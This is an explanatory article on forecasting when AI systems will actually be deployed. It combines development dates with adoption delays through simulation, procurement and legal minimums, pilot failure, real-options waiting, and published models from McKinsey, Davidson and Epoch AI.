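A positive correlation between two durations widens the distribution of their sum but narrows the distribution of their difference. The standard deviation of the difference is a in Clark's formula, so a positive correlation makes a smaller and reduces the merge bias.

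Urgency doesn't change the early dates, because it takes effect only after two years. It brings the 90th percentile forward by about ten months under the sum rule. It has much less effect under the maximum rule, because a hospital that started preparing today has usually finished or nearly finished by the time a late system arrives.

A forecaster rarely has the data to estimate ρ. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* advises that a nominal correlation is better than none for costs, and the same seems sensible for durations. But it's often easier to model the cause of the correlation directly, as GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* describes. For example, the planner estimates the chance of a funding crisis and the factor by which it would lengthen the work, then applies that factor to every duration the crisis would affect. This makes the durations correlated without anyone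 having to guess ρ.

### A simulation recipe

Exact formulas soon run out. Möhring reports a proof that, for project networks in general, an efficient method of calculating the chance of finishing by a given date is very unlikely to exist. Simulation avoids the problem and can deal with any mixture of distributions and dependence. The recipe for a single adopter is short:

1. Draw a development time D from its distribution.
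2. Draw a starting point s that fits this D. An adopter who waits for the system has s = D. One who gets a year's notice has s = D − 1, or s = 0 if the system is less than a year away.
3. Draw A and m, allowing for anything they share with D, such as a funding crisis or urgency.
4. Calculate T = max(D, s + A) + m, and record whether D or s + A was larger.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. Report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of T, and how often each term was the larger one.

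In Python, with the hospital's figures:

```
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n = 10_000

D = rng.exponential(2.0, n)
A = rng.exponential(1.5, n)
# A = np.where(D > 2, A / 2, A)    # urgency after two years
s = np.zeros(n)                    # s = D gives the sum rule
m = np.zeros(n)

T = np.maximum(D, s + A) + m
print(np.percentile(T, [10, 50, 90]))
print((D > s + A).mean())          # how often development was binding
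```

The program should print percentiles close to 0.7, 2.1 and 5.3, and a share close to 0.57. Van Slyke calculated that 10,000 runs are enough to bring an estimated probability within one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time. In 1963 that many runs of a 200-job network could take an IBM computer 20 minutes, while a laptop runs the program above in well under a second.

Changing the line for s shows how much advance notice helps. The average deployment time is 2.91 years for a hospital with a year's notice, compared with 2.64 for one that starts today and 3.5 for one that waits. So in this example, a year's notice gives more than two thirds of the benefit of starting immediately.

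The forecaster can use the last number the program prints to see which delay to worry about. Van Slyke called the chance that a job lies on the longest path its criticality index, and gave an example in which a job off the critical path identified by PERT was critical more often than any other. The hospital's case is less extreme. Judging by the averages, development is critical and preparation has six months to spare, yet preparation finishes last in 43% of futures. Reducing preparation's average from 1.5 years to 1 would bring the average deployment date forward by almost four months, but would save no time if the durations were fixed.

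The choice of distribution also affects the date. Van Slyke ran one network with three shapes for the job durations. With beta distributions, which PERT assumes, the simulated average was 1.0 later than PERT's. It was 2.7 later with triangular distributions and 5.6 later with uniform ones, which had the widest spread. The jobs with high criticality indexes were the same each time. Ballesteros-Pérez argues that the shape hardly matters in a project with three or more jobs in a row, as long as the means and standard deviations are right, because adding durations smooths out the differences in shape. A forecast built from one development time and one adoption lag gets little of that smoothing, so it's worth running the program with at least two shapes.

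## How should delays that cannot be shortened be represented?

The simulated hospital had no final steps because m was zero. Forecasters can represent such steps in several ways, so two forecasters who agree on how long the steps take can still get dates months apart.

### Steps that follow preparation and steps that run alongside it

The formula T = max(D, s + A) + m adds the time for the final steps as a constant, m. This is right for steps that need both the system and the finished preparation. Shadow mode is one such step, because the AI can't process a hospital's scans until the hospital has an IT platform to run it on.

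Other steps need only the system. A security officer can audit the software while colleagues are still setting up the platform. Steps like this put a floor under the gap instead of adding to it:

T = max(D + m, s + A)

Suppose the system arrives at month 24, the hospital starts preparing today and needs 27 months, and the final steps take six months. When the system arrives, the hospital still has three months of preparation left. If the final steps have to follow preparation, the system goes live at month 33, nine months after it arrives. If they can run alongside the remaining preparation, it goes live at month 30, six months after it arrives.

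The two formulas give the same gap if the hospital finishes preparing before the system arrives. Otherwise, they differ by the shorter of m and the remaining preparation time. If the hospital starts its 27 months of preparation only when the system arrives, the gap is 33 months under the first formula and 27 under the second.

Most adopters will have some steps of each kind, so it's best to split m. If two of the six months are a software audit that can run alongside preparation and the other four are shadow mode, the hospital goes live at max(24 + 2, 27) + 4 = 31 months.

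### The chance of an early finish

The length of the final steps is usually uncertain too. The table compares five ways to describe a delay that averages 12 months from the capability date, and gives the chance that the delay has ended by each date.

| Model of the delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential wait | 22% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of 12 months | 11% | 34% | 66% | 89% |
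| Nothing for 3 months, then an exponential wait averaging 9 | 0% | 28% | 63% | 90% |
| Four exponential stages averaging 3 months each | 2% | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| Fixed at 12 months | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A single exponential wait gives the hospital a 22% chance of finishing within three months. With four stages in a row, such as contracting, security review, connection and shadow mode, the chance falls to 2%, because a quick total needs nearly everything to go quickly. For four stages averaging three months each, the chance of finishing by month t is

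1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/3

The shifted distribution in the third row rules out early dates, which makes sense if the forecaster is sure of the minimum delay. By 12 months, the four uncertain models are within ten percentage points of one another. The choice of model therefore matters a lot when forecasting whether any hospital like this one will use the system within three months, but much less when forecasting use within two years.

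In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Trietsch and Baker (2011) report in *PERT 21* that a lognormal was statistically plausible for the job durations in every set of project records they tested, sometimes after correcting for unreported early finishes. The standard deviation was typically about as large as the mean. These results seem a good reason to try a lognormal instead of an exponential for the time above the floor.

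Trietsch and Baker also warn that splitting a delay into many independent stages makes the total look too predictable. To allow for shared causes, they multiply all the stages by one common random factor. If that factor is equally likely to halve all four stages or to lengthen them all by half, the chance of finishing within three months rises from 2% to about 7%.

In a test on a family of nine projects, eight would have missed deadlines that should have had a 90% chance of being met according to the usual method, which treats jobs as independent. This was mainly because the estimates were consistently optimistic. When the deadlines included a common factor estimated from the other projects in the family, eight of the nine projects would have met them.

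### When the budget opens once a year

Some delays depend on the date, so no single duration describes them well. Suppose the hospital can sign new contracts only when an annual budget opens, at months 10, 22 and 34. If G(x) is the first opening on or after month x, then

T = G(max(D, s + A)) + m

The hospital with D = 24, A = 18 and m = 6, which starts preparing today, goes live at month 30 without the budget rule. With the rule, it misses the month-22 opening by two months, waits until month 34 and goes live at month 40. If the developers finish at month 22 instead of month 24, the hospital goes live at month 28, 12 months sooner. If they finish at month 34, it still goes live at month 40.

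A forecaster could approximate the rule by adding its average wait of six months to m. This is reasonable when averaging over many hospitals with different budget dates, but it gives month 36 for this hospital, which could not go live then.

The American military has a gate whose opening date is uncertain. When Congress has not agreed a full budget by the start of the fiscal year, it passes a continuing resolution to provide temporary funding. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) reports that the department operated under continuing resolutions in nine of the previous ten fiscal years, and that they prevent new programmes from starting. *Fiscal 2027 Stopgap Budget is Both Good, Bad News*, from the National Guard's association, NGAUS, reports that the resolution for the year beginning in October 2026 runs through 11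 December. A new programme that was ready on 1 October would therefore wait at least ten weeks.

About half of 74 acquisition programmes reported that continuing resolutions had disrupted their schedules, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026). Officials can request exceptions, so a forecaster should treat the resulting delay as likely but not certain.

### Pilots that fail

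The hospital's final steps include a pilot, and so far every pilot has succeeded. Suppose instead that a pilot takes five months and has a one in four chance of success, and that the hospital starts another as soon as one fails. Call the expected time to a success E. The hospital always spends the first five months, and in three cases out of four it is then back where it started:

E = 5 + 0.75E, so E = 5/0.25 = 20 months

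The time to a first success varies widely around the average. A quarter of such hospitals succeed by month 5 and 58% by month 15, but about one in ten still has no success after 40 months. If each failure adds three months of redesign before the next attempt, the expected time rises to 29 months. A hospital that ran four independent pilots at once would have a 68% chance of at least one success by month 5.

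This calculation assumes that each pilot has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier pilots. If the hospital learns from its failures, so that the chance of success rises from 25% to 50%, then 75%, then 100%, the expected time is only 11 months. Alternatively, a quarter of hospitals might be able to make the system work, while the rest face an obstacle that another pilot won't remove. In that case, 25% succeed by month 5 and none succeed later. A quarter of first pilots succeed under all of these assumptions, so a forecaster needs data on second and third attempts to choose between them.

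Organisations may also give up. If every hospital stops after two failed pilots, 56% never adopt. The hospitals that succeed take seven months on average, so a researcher who studied only those would conclude that piloting is fairly quick.

Both kinds of delay fit into the earlier simulation. With all durations in months:

```
ready = np.maximum(D, s + A)
start = 10 + 12 * np.ceil((ready - 10) / 12)   # budgets open at months 10, 22, 34 ...
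pilots = rng.geometric(0.25, n)                # attempts up to the first success
T = start + 5 * pilots
```

### Organisations that never adopt

If a share n of organisations never adopts, and F(t) is the chance that one of the others has adopted by time t, the chance for any organisation is (1 − n) × F(t). With n = 40% and an exponential delay averaging 12 months for the rest, 38% of all organisations have adopted after one year and 52% after two. The share never passes 60%. The average delay across all organisations is infinite, so it is better to report the share that never adopts separately from the delay among the others. If n is above 50%, there is also no median adoption date.

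*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes where companies stall in the six stages a project has to pass through: choosing a model, integration with company systems, governance, redesign of the work, adoption by staff, and measurable business value. In one example, a global bank built a capable assistant for regulatory compliance in a weekend, then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to fit it to the bank's access rules and scattered old data before abandoning it.

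For a forecaster, the bank has a known capability date but no deployment date. The bank could have tidied its data and access rules early. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes a similar example, a professional-services firm whose "same" process had dozens of regional variants. Standardising those variants would belong in A.

The evidence that projects fail at these stages, and how often, is weak. Costa works for a technology services firm, drew the stages from a non-random set of client projects, and calls the survival rates illustrative. If 60% of projects pass each of six stages, about 5% pass all six, which matches a finding Costa cites from MIT's Project NANDA that about 95% of corporate generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. But the same share would pass all six if five stages stopped no projects and the sixth stopped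 95%. The Harvard article draws on a meeting of leaders from a dozen organisations and has a co-author from Microsoft, which sells AI.

A company can also use a tool every day without any measurable effect on profit, so the 5% is not a deployment rate. Using it in the pilot formula with five-month pilots would give an expected delay of 100 months.

### Waiting by choice

Some organisations could start now but choose to wait because they expect a better system soon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this decision with real-options theory, which treats the freedom to invest later as valuable in itself. A firm first chooses whether to deploy, run a pilot or wait. If it pilots or waits, it sees how good the new AI models are in the next period and deploys only if that is profitable.

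Let q be the quality of today's models and Q that of the next period's, which is uncertain. The firm's own skill at using AI is k, and its income in each period is k times the quality of the model it uses. Deployment costs C, which the firm can't recover, and δ discounts the future. The three choices are worth:

- Deploy now: kq − C + δ(k + a)(q + ρ(mean of Q − q))
- Wait: δ × mean of max(kQ − C, 0)
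- Pilot: −c + δ × mean of max((k + b)Q − C, 0)

Here, a is the skill the firm gains by deploying, b is the skill it gains from a pilot, and c is the pilot's cost. The important quantity is ρ, the share of future improvement that the firm can get from a system installed today without paying for a new installation. ρ is high when the firm can easily swap the system's model.

In Tewari's illustration, quality is 1 today and is expected to be 1.8 next period. With ρ = 0.2, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117, so the firm should run a pilot. With ρ = 0.8, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is clearly the best option. The best choice changes from a pilot to deploying now at a ρ of about 0.48. If next period's expected quality is 2.4 instead, that threshold rises to about 0.73, so faster progress can be a reason to commit later.

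More uncertainty about Q, with the same average, raises the value of waiting and of piloting but doesn't change the value of deploying now, because a firm that has waited or piloted can ignore a disappointing model and still benefit from a very good one. The pilot is worth its cost only if it teaches the firm something it can still use with the next model. In the illustration, the pilot is worth up to 0.223 to the firm and costs 0.12.

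Tewari also gives a continuous-time version, without pilots, in which the value of frontier models drifts upward at rate μ with volatility σ. The firm deploys once quality reaches a threshold:

threshold = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)C/(vk)

The first part is the extra margin the firm demands before giving up its option to wait, where β is the positive root of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0 and r is the discount rate. The second part is the break-even quality, where v is the income per unit of quality and skill. With Tewari's r = 10% and μ = 2.5% a year, the firm waits until models reach 1.9 times the break-even quality if volatility is 20%, and 2.9 times if it is 40%. A more skilled firm, or one with a more modular system, has a lower threshold.

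The direction of these effects is more useful than their size, and the threshold is a poor basis for estimating a delay in months. At 20% volatility and those growth rates, models would take about 128 years on average to get from break-even to the threshold. The formula also works only if the models' value grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is hard to reconcile with recent AI progress. Tewari, who works at an AI-focused investment firm, presents the numbers as illustrations, and the paper contains no data on real firms.

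A forecaster should keep the time a firm chooses to wait out of m, because the two respond to different things. In Tewari's model, a rival that threatens to take customers lowers the value of waiting and can make the firm deploy at once. Such a rival doesn't change the time a hospital needs in shadow mode. If a firm hasn't begun to prepare because it expects something better, that delay belongs in s and may lengthen when forecasts of AI progress become more optimistic.

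### Physical, legal and customary minimums

When people call a step fixed, they may mean that it physically cannot go faster, that the law forbids speeding it up, or that it has always taken that long.

A hospital that wants to know whether AI reduces interval cancers in breast screening has to wait at least one screening interval, which is three years in England. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* defines an interval cancer as one that doctors detect after a negative screen but before the next appointment. Adding more hospitals to the pilot speeds up recruitment but doesn't shorten the interval.

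But the hospital can accept evidence that arrives sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which published its results in stages. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support, against 5.1 with standard reading. A hospital that considers detection rates sufficient can decide at that stage. So even a physical minimum depends on what evidence the adopter requires.

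Legal minimums are easier to look up, and many are short. The UK Government's *Guidance on Time Periods* (2024) explains that public buyers must normally give suppliers at least 25 days to bid if bidding is electronic and all the documents are available at the start. After announcing the winner, the buyer must wait at least eight working days before signing the contract, according to the UK Government's *Contract Award Notices and Standstill*. Together these periods come to about five weeks, plus the time the buyer takes to assess the bids.

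Early preparation can shorten even the bidding period, which falls to ten days if the buyer published a notice of the planned purchase between 40 days and 12 months before the tender. A buyer who expects to tender in 24 months cannot shorten the period by publishing the notice today, because it would be too old by then. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) has a similar rule that cuts the period from 35 days to 15.

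Laws also change during a long forecast. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* reports that in September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's procurement directives with a single regulation. *From three Directives to one Regulation*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a new procedure in the proposal that would let a public buyer set out a problem, test and validate solutions, and then buy the successful one directly. Testing would then happen during procurement instead of after it.

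French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing new technology, and courts have considered whether they must do so before a pilot. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended a media company's AI tools until it had consulted its council. A court in Nanterre had earlier stopped tools that the employer described as being in a "pilot phase", according to the National Law Review's *Deployment of AI in the Workplace in France* (2025). But CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* describes a test of Microsoft's office assistant that did not require consultation. A forecaster should add the durations of the consultation and the pilot if consultation must come first, but can let them overlap if consultation only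 has to come before full use.

Much of the remaining delay is set by custom. In advice written under older British rules, the Local Government Association told councils in a hurry to look first at the phases they control, such as assessing bids and negotiating, because no law set a minimum length for those. Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* lists 30 days to award a contract worth up to $250,000 and 365 days for one above $50 million. These are guidelines for planning staff workloads, so they don't show that a $60 million purchase has to take 365 days.

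The Department of War's board for removing obstacles can waive only "non-statutory requirements". A forecaster could therefore estimate m for a military adopter under pressure by keeping the statutory steps and shortening the others. However, skipping a test loses the information it would have given, so some waived steps may lead to failures later.

Records of past projects can make a customary duration look like one that cannot be shortened. *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies* (Colin and Vanhoucke, 2015) examines a construction project in which staff reported that 35 of 71 activities took exactly the planned time. Some of those probably finished early or could have, since workers have little reason to report an early finish and tend to use up the time they have. If a department plans 30 days for every security review, its records will show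 many reviews of 30 days and few shorter ones, whatever the true minimum is.

### Asking the people who run procurement

Records are therefore not enough to estimate m, and the forecaster has to talk to the people who do the work. "How long does procurement take?" is a poor question, because the answer will mix early work, late work and waiting. It is better to go through the steps one at a time and ask:

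- Does this step need the finished system, the result of another step, or neither?
- What stops it from being shorter? If it's a law, which one? If it's a committee, could the committee meet specially?
- What is the fastest anyone here has done it, and what was different that time?
- How often does it fail, and what happens then?

The answers to the first question separate A from m and show which late steps can run at the same time. The answers to the second and third give the floor. To estimate the uncertainty above the floor, training slides from Experts in Uncertainty suggest asking for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and the person's confidence that the true value lies in the range, in that order. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.

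Asking several people also helps. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, warn against relying on one expert and against forcing a group to agree. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* sets out four steps for conservation researchers: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Under this protocol, the head of procurement, the security officer and a clinician would each answer alone, compare their reasons and revise their answers privately. The forecaster would then combine the revised answers.

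Suppose the hospital's final steps have a floor of three months, and the group's combined range for those steps is 4 to 14 months with 80% confidence. The forecaster can treat 4 and 14 as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Subtracting the floor leaves 1 and 11 months, and a lognormal distribution with those percentiles has a median of √(1 × 11), or 3.3 months. Adding the floor back gives the final steps a median of 6.3 months and a mean of 8.1.

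Trietsch and Baker would also check how accurate the same people's earlier estimates were. If past work above the floor took one and a half times as long as this group predicted, the forecaster should increase the 3.3 months to about 5, which moves the median to 8 months. The three-month floor stays the same unless somebody can name a step in it that the hospital could do sooner.

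## How have published forecasts combined development and adoption?

Forecasters can ask one hospital's procurement staff about adoption, but they can't survey a whole economy that way, so for broader questions they either estimate adoption from the history of other technologies or leave it out. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, included adoption in a 2017 model of how quickly machines would take over work activities. The model's dates are outdated, but its method is worth studying because it has an explicit stage for each delay and uses both the sum rule and the maximum rule.

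### McKinsey's four stages

McKinsey divides occupations into activities, such as discussing operational plans with colleagues. The model's 2023 update, in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, covers more than 2,100 activities from some 850 occupations. Each activity goes through four stages:

1. Technical feasibility. An activity needs several capabilities, such as understanding language or finding a route. It becomes feasible when the slowest of them reaches the level the activity requires.
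2. Solution development. Engineers turn the capabilities into a product for that activity. This takes one year on average in the earliest scenario and nine in the latest.
3. Economic feasibility. Employers wait until the product costs no more than the wages of the people who do the work.
4. Adoption. The share of the work that machines do then rises along an S-shaped curve. It reaches half after about 5 to 16 years and 90% after about 8 to 28.

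Written as one formula, with dates and durations in years:

half adoption = max(slowest capability + solution development, cost date) + time to half on the curve

The time to develop the slowest capability is itself a maximum, because different laboratories can work on language, vision and movement at the same time. The other maximum accounts for prices falling while engineers are still building the product, and the remaining times are added together.

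McKinsey's formula treats every employer like the hospital that does nothing until the system appears. The adoption curve starts when an affordable product goes on sale, whether employers had two years' warning or twenty.

Solution development could count as part of either development or adoption. Suppliers do this work, so from an employer's point of view it belongs in D. A forecaster whose capability date already assumes a finished product will count the work twice unless they leave this stage out.

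This example uses made-up figures to show how the stages combine for heavy-truck driving. Suppose that driving a truck requires machines to perceive the road, plan a route and control the vehicle, and that these capabilities arrive 7, 2 and 4 years from today, respectively. Building a product takes five years, and the adoption curve takes ten years to reach its halfway point.

| | High-wage country | Low-wage country |
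|---|---|---|
| Slowest capability arrives | 7 | 7 |
| Product is ready | 12 | 12 |
| Cost falls to drivers' wages | 9 | 20 |
| Adoption begins | 12 | 20 |
| Machines do half the driving | 22 | 30 |

If researchers solve perception in year 4 instead of year 7, the high-wage country reaches half adoption three years sooner, in year 19. The low-wage country's date doesn't change, because its employers are waiting for the price to fall. Solving perception even earlier wouldn't speed up adoption in either country, since vehicle control also arrives in year 4. McKinsey expects slower adoption in China, India and Mexico than in richer countries because of their lower wages.

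For a capability that already exists and is cheap enough, the only remaining delays are product development and adoption. Half adoption takes 6 years in the fastest case (1 for development plus 5 for adoption) and 25 years in the slowest (9 plus 16). Reaching 90% adoption takes 9 to 37 years. These ranges pair the fastest development with the fastest adoption and the slowest with the slowest, so if the two delays vary independently, most activities should fall well inside them.

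### The Bass curve

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the curve in 1969 as a way to forecast sales of new consumer goods. Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product. The curve follows from one assumption about how quickly the others join them:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. They adopt at a rate of p per year on their own initiative, plus q times the share who already have. A large q means that people mostly copy one another. With q = 0, the equation gives the exponential wait used earlier for the hospital. Starting from no users at all, the solution is

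F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

McKinsey's fastest curve corresponds to p of about 0.02 and q of about 0.70, and its slowest to p of about 0.011 and q of about 0.17. The table gives the share of eventual users who have adopted by each date.

| Years after adoption begins | Fastest curve | Slowest curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 24% |
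| 20 | almost 100% | 69% |

Early data on AI use are a weak guide to which adoption curve the economy is on. After a year, 1% of potential users have adopted on the slowest curve and 3% on the fastest, a difference that a survey of a few hundred firms could easily miss. By year 5, the shares are 8% and 50%. Copying accounts for most new adoption once the share of adopters, F, exceeds p/q, which happens after about four years on the slowest curve and one on the fastest.

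A forecaster can fit a Bass curve to past sales without knowing why buyers waited. Some late adopters were stuck in procurement, some ran pilots that failed, and some didn't need the product until a competitor bought it. An employer can start procurement early, but can't copy a competitor that hasn't acted yet. The curve represents all these delays with only p and q, so it can't show how much time early preparation would save.

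F is a share of eventual users, so the forecaster still has to allow separately for organisations that never adopt. If 40% of firms never adopt, the fastest curve takes about 7.2 years, instead of five, to reach half of all firms.

### The slowest of several uncertain dates

Experts disagree about when each capability will arrive, and a modeller has to decide how to handle that disagreement before taking the latest arrival date. If a late scenario uses the 75th percentile for each capability, the chance that all of them exist by the resulting date can be well below 75%. Suppose each of the three capabilities for truck driving has a 75% chance of arriving by 2040. The latest of the three 75th percentiles is then 2040, but if the capabilities are independent, the chance that all three exist by 2040 is 0.75³, or 42%.

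This is merge bias again. The late scenario is likely to be too early, because to be 75% sure of all three capabilities, the modeller needs a date by which each has a 91% chance of existing. The early scenario is close to impossible, because if each capability has a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all three do is below 2%.

AI capabilities share chips, data and training methods, which reduces the bias, so the true chance for 2040 is probably between 42% and 75%.

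### How McKinsey's technical dates fared

The 2017 dates for language were in fact much too late. McKinsey had given 2027 as the earliest year in which machines might match the median person at understanding natural language. Its 2023 update changed that date to 2023, so by McKinsey's assessment, machines reached this level four years before the earliest date in the original range.

The central estimates moved much further. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI* compares the 2017 and 2023 dates for human-level performance, all of them approximate:

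| Capability | Estimate in 2017 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 |

An activity's feasibility date is the maximum of the dates for the capabilities it needs, so a change in one capability's date may not move the activity's date by the same amount. For example, an activity that needs human-level language, reasoning and coordination becomes feasible in 2055 on the 2017 dates, when language arrives, and in 2035 on the 2023 dates, when coordination arrives. The language date moved by 30 years but the activity's date moved by only 20, and faster progress in language after 2023 would not make the activity feasible any sooner.

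According to McKinsey, about 40% of the activities that workers perform need at least a median human level of language understanding, which had limited how much work could be automated. The share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 70%. For managing and developing staff, the figure rose from 16% to 49%.

The adoption midpoint moved by about eight years, far less than the 30-year shift in the central language date. In the 2017 model, automation reaches half of the time spent on work activities between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint of about 2053. The 2023 update puts this between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045.

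Part of the explanation is probably that the original midpoint didn't depend much on the hardest language work. It fell in 2053, two years before the central date for language, so other activities must have made up most of the first half. Physical work also matters to the total, and generative AI hardly changed McKinsey's estimates for it. The later stages (product development, falling costs and the adoption curve) still take years, whatever the technical dates.

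McKinsey's experts also gave a narrower range of technical dates in 2023 than in 2017, which McKinsey interprets as greater confidence. There is a good case for making the range wider instead. The 2017 range was too narrow at the early end, and language capabilities arrived decades before the experts' central estimate, so they have little reason to be more confident about when coordination or dexterity will arrive.

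*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing technologies could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US working hours. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% to 70% in the 2023 report, because it covers only the United States and uses the late scenario of the experts' estimates. In the early scenario, machines could still perform 60% to 70% of working hours worldwide.

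Because the 57% includes technologies demonstrated only in a laboratory, much of the product development may still lie ahead. Yee and colleagues say that adoption "may take decades". A rough check is to add the 2017 delays of 6 to 25 years to late 2025. If everything in the 57% were already cheap enough, machines would be doing half of it, or a little more than a quarter of US working hours, sometime between 2031 and 2050.

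Yee and colleagues also estimate that AI agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. They get this by multiplying employment and wages in each occupation by the adoption expected in a midpoint scenario. The estimate therefore depends on adoption as well as on what AI can do, and it would fall if adoption were slower, even if the technology improved as expected.

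### The 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers

The survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task also gave a median of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Readers could take 2047 as the capability date and 2116 as the deployment date, and Sarma and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

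Katja Grace and her colleagues defined full automation in their survey as the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for this question as well. Both dates are therefore estimates of development time, and the gap between them should contain no adoption lag.

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate once machines can do every task better and more cheaply. Perhaps respondents thought of a job as more than its tasks. Or the word "occupation" may have reminded them of licensing rules and customers who prefer a human, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. In that case, their answers include an unknown amount of adoption lag.

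The size of the gap is also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. This shrank the gap from 104 years to 69. Procurement, training and regulation did not change enough between the surveys to explain a 35-year drop. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

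A forecaster could still add a separate adoption estimate to the 2047 date. McKinsey's 6 to 25 years would put 50% adoption between 2053 and 2072. The survey question already requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so the forecaster doesn't need to add time for costs to fall. The total is crude because 2047 is the middle of a very wide distribution, and because McKinsey drew its adoption times from technologies far less capable than a machine that can do everything.

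The 2047 estimate is getting old. It comes from a 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues still described in early 2026 as the most recent large survey of experts. By then, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. If the capability date is 2035 instead of 2047, the same sum gives 2041 to 2060. Changing the source of the capability date therefore shifts the result by 12 years, less than the 19-year gap between McKinsey's fast and slow cases.

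### Davidson's model: what AI could do and what it does

Many recent forecasts, including Tom Davidson's influential 2023 model, start from computing power. Davidson's model projects "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His main measure is the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily perform all of them.

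The time depends on how much effective compute must grow to reach the harder milestone and how quickly it grows. Davidson's best guess is that it must grow by a factor of 10,000. That takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. The median estimate was about three years.

The word "could" excludes adoption from this figure, so an AI system counts towards the 20% even if no employer has bought it. Davidson estimated actual use separately, by judgement rather than with the model. He estimated that AI use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if developers manage to make AI do what people intend. His reasons included ordinary deployment delays, resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and caution about handing decisions to AI.

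Davidson's three-year estimate for capability and ten-year estimate for use cover periods that start at different times, so subtracting one from the other does not give the adoption lag. A forecaster also needs the lag at the start, which these estimates don't include. Suppose employers reach 20% use two years after AI can do 20% of tasks. Counting from when AI can do 20% of tasks, it can do all of them after three years, but employers reach 95% use only after twelve. The gap between capability and use grows from two years to about nine.

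Davidson also gave reasons why use might spread faster. A company might keep its best systems for its own research and release them only when they were far more capable than people. Employers could then go from little use to heavy use very quickly. Davidson was not confident in the ten-year figure.

Adoption matters in one part of the model. AI can bring later milestones forward by speeding up AI research, but only if AI developers use it. Davidson's more aggressive assumption was that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would have automated 40% of the tasks in AI research, making that research about 1.8 times as fast.

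At that speed, 18 months of research takes 10 months. If the developers need six months to start using the AI, they do six months of work at the old speed and the other twelve months' worth in 6.7 months. The research then takes 12.7 months, so everybody gets the next capability 2.7 months later. In this example, one organisation's adoption lag is part of another's development time. Davidson expected these internal delays to be shorter than those in the wider economy, which seems reasonable for a company that builds the AI it is adopting.

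### GATE: frictions as costs

*GATE* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses Davidson's idea of a compute gap in a model of the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more investment. Within the compute gap, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore lets AI automate another quarter of the tasks that remained at the start.

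Being able to automate a task is still not the same as doing it in GATE, because somebody must supply the computing power to run the AI. The number of "digital workers" on a task is

digital workers = compute allocated to the task / compute needed to match one human worker

If a million units of compute are available for a task and matching one worker takes 1,000 units, AI can do the work of 1,000 people. An economy with 50,000 people in that job could automate only 2% of the work until more chips were available. The formula for a single hospital leaves out this delay. A hospital can sign its contract and train its staff but still have to wait because the supplier has no computing capacity.

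In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest and which tasks to automate, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner automates a task when the benefits exceed the costs and enough compute is available. The model leaves out purchasing committees, legal challenges and disappointing pilot projects. Epoch AI describes it as a benchmark with minimal market frictions, so its dates are better read as estimates of how quickly a well-coordinated economy could automate than as forecasts of when employers will.

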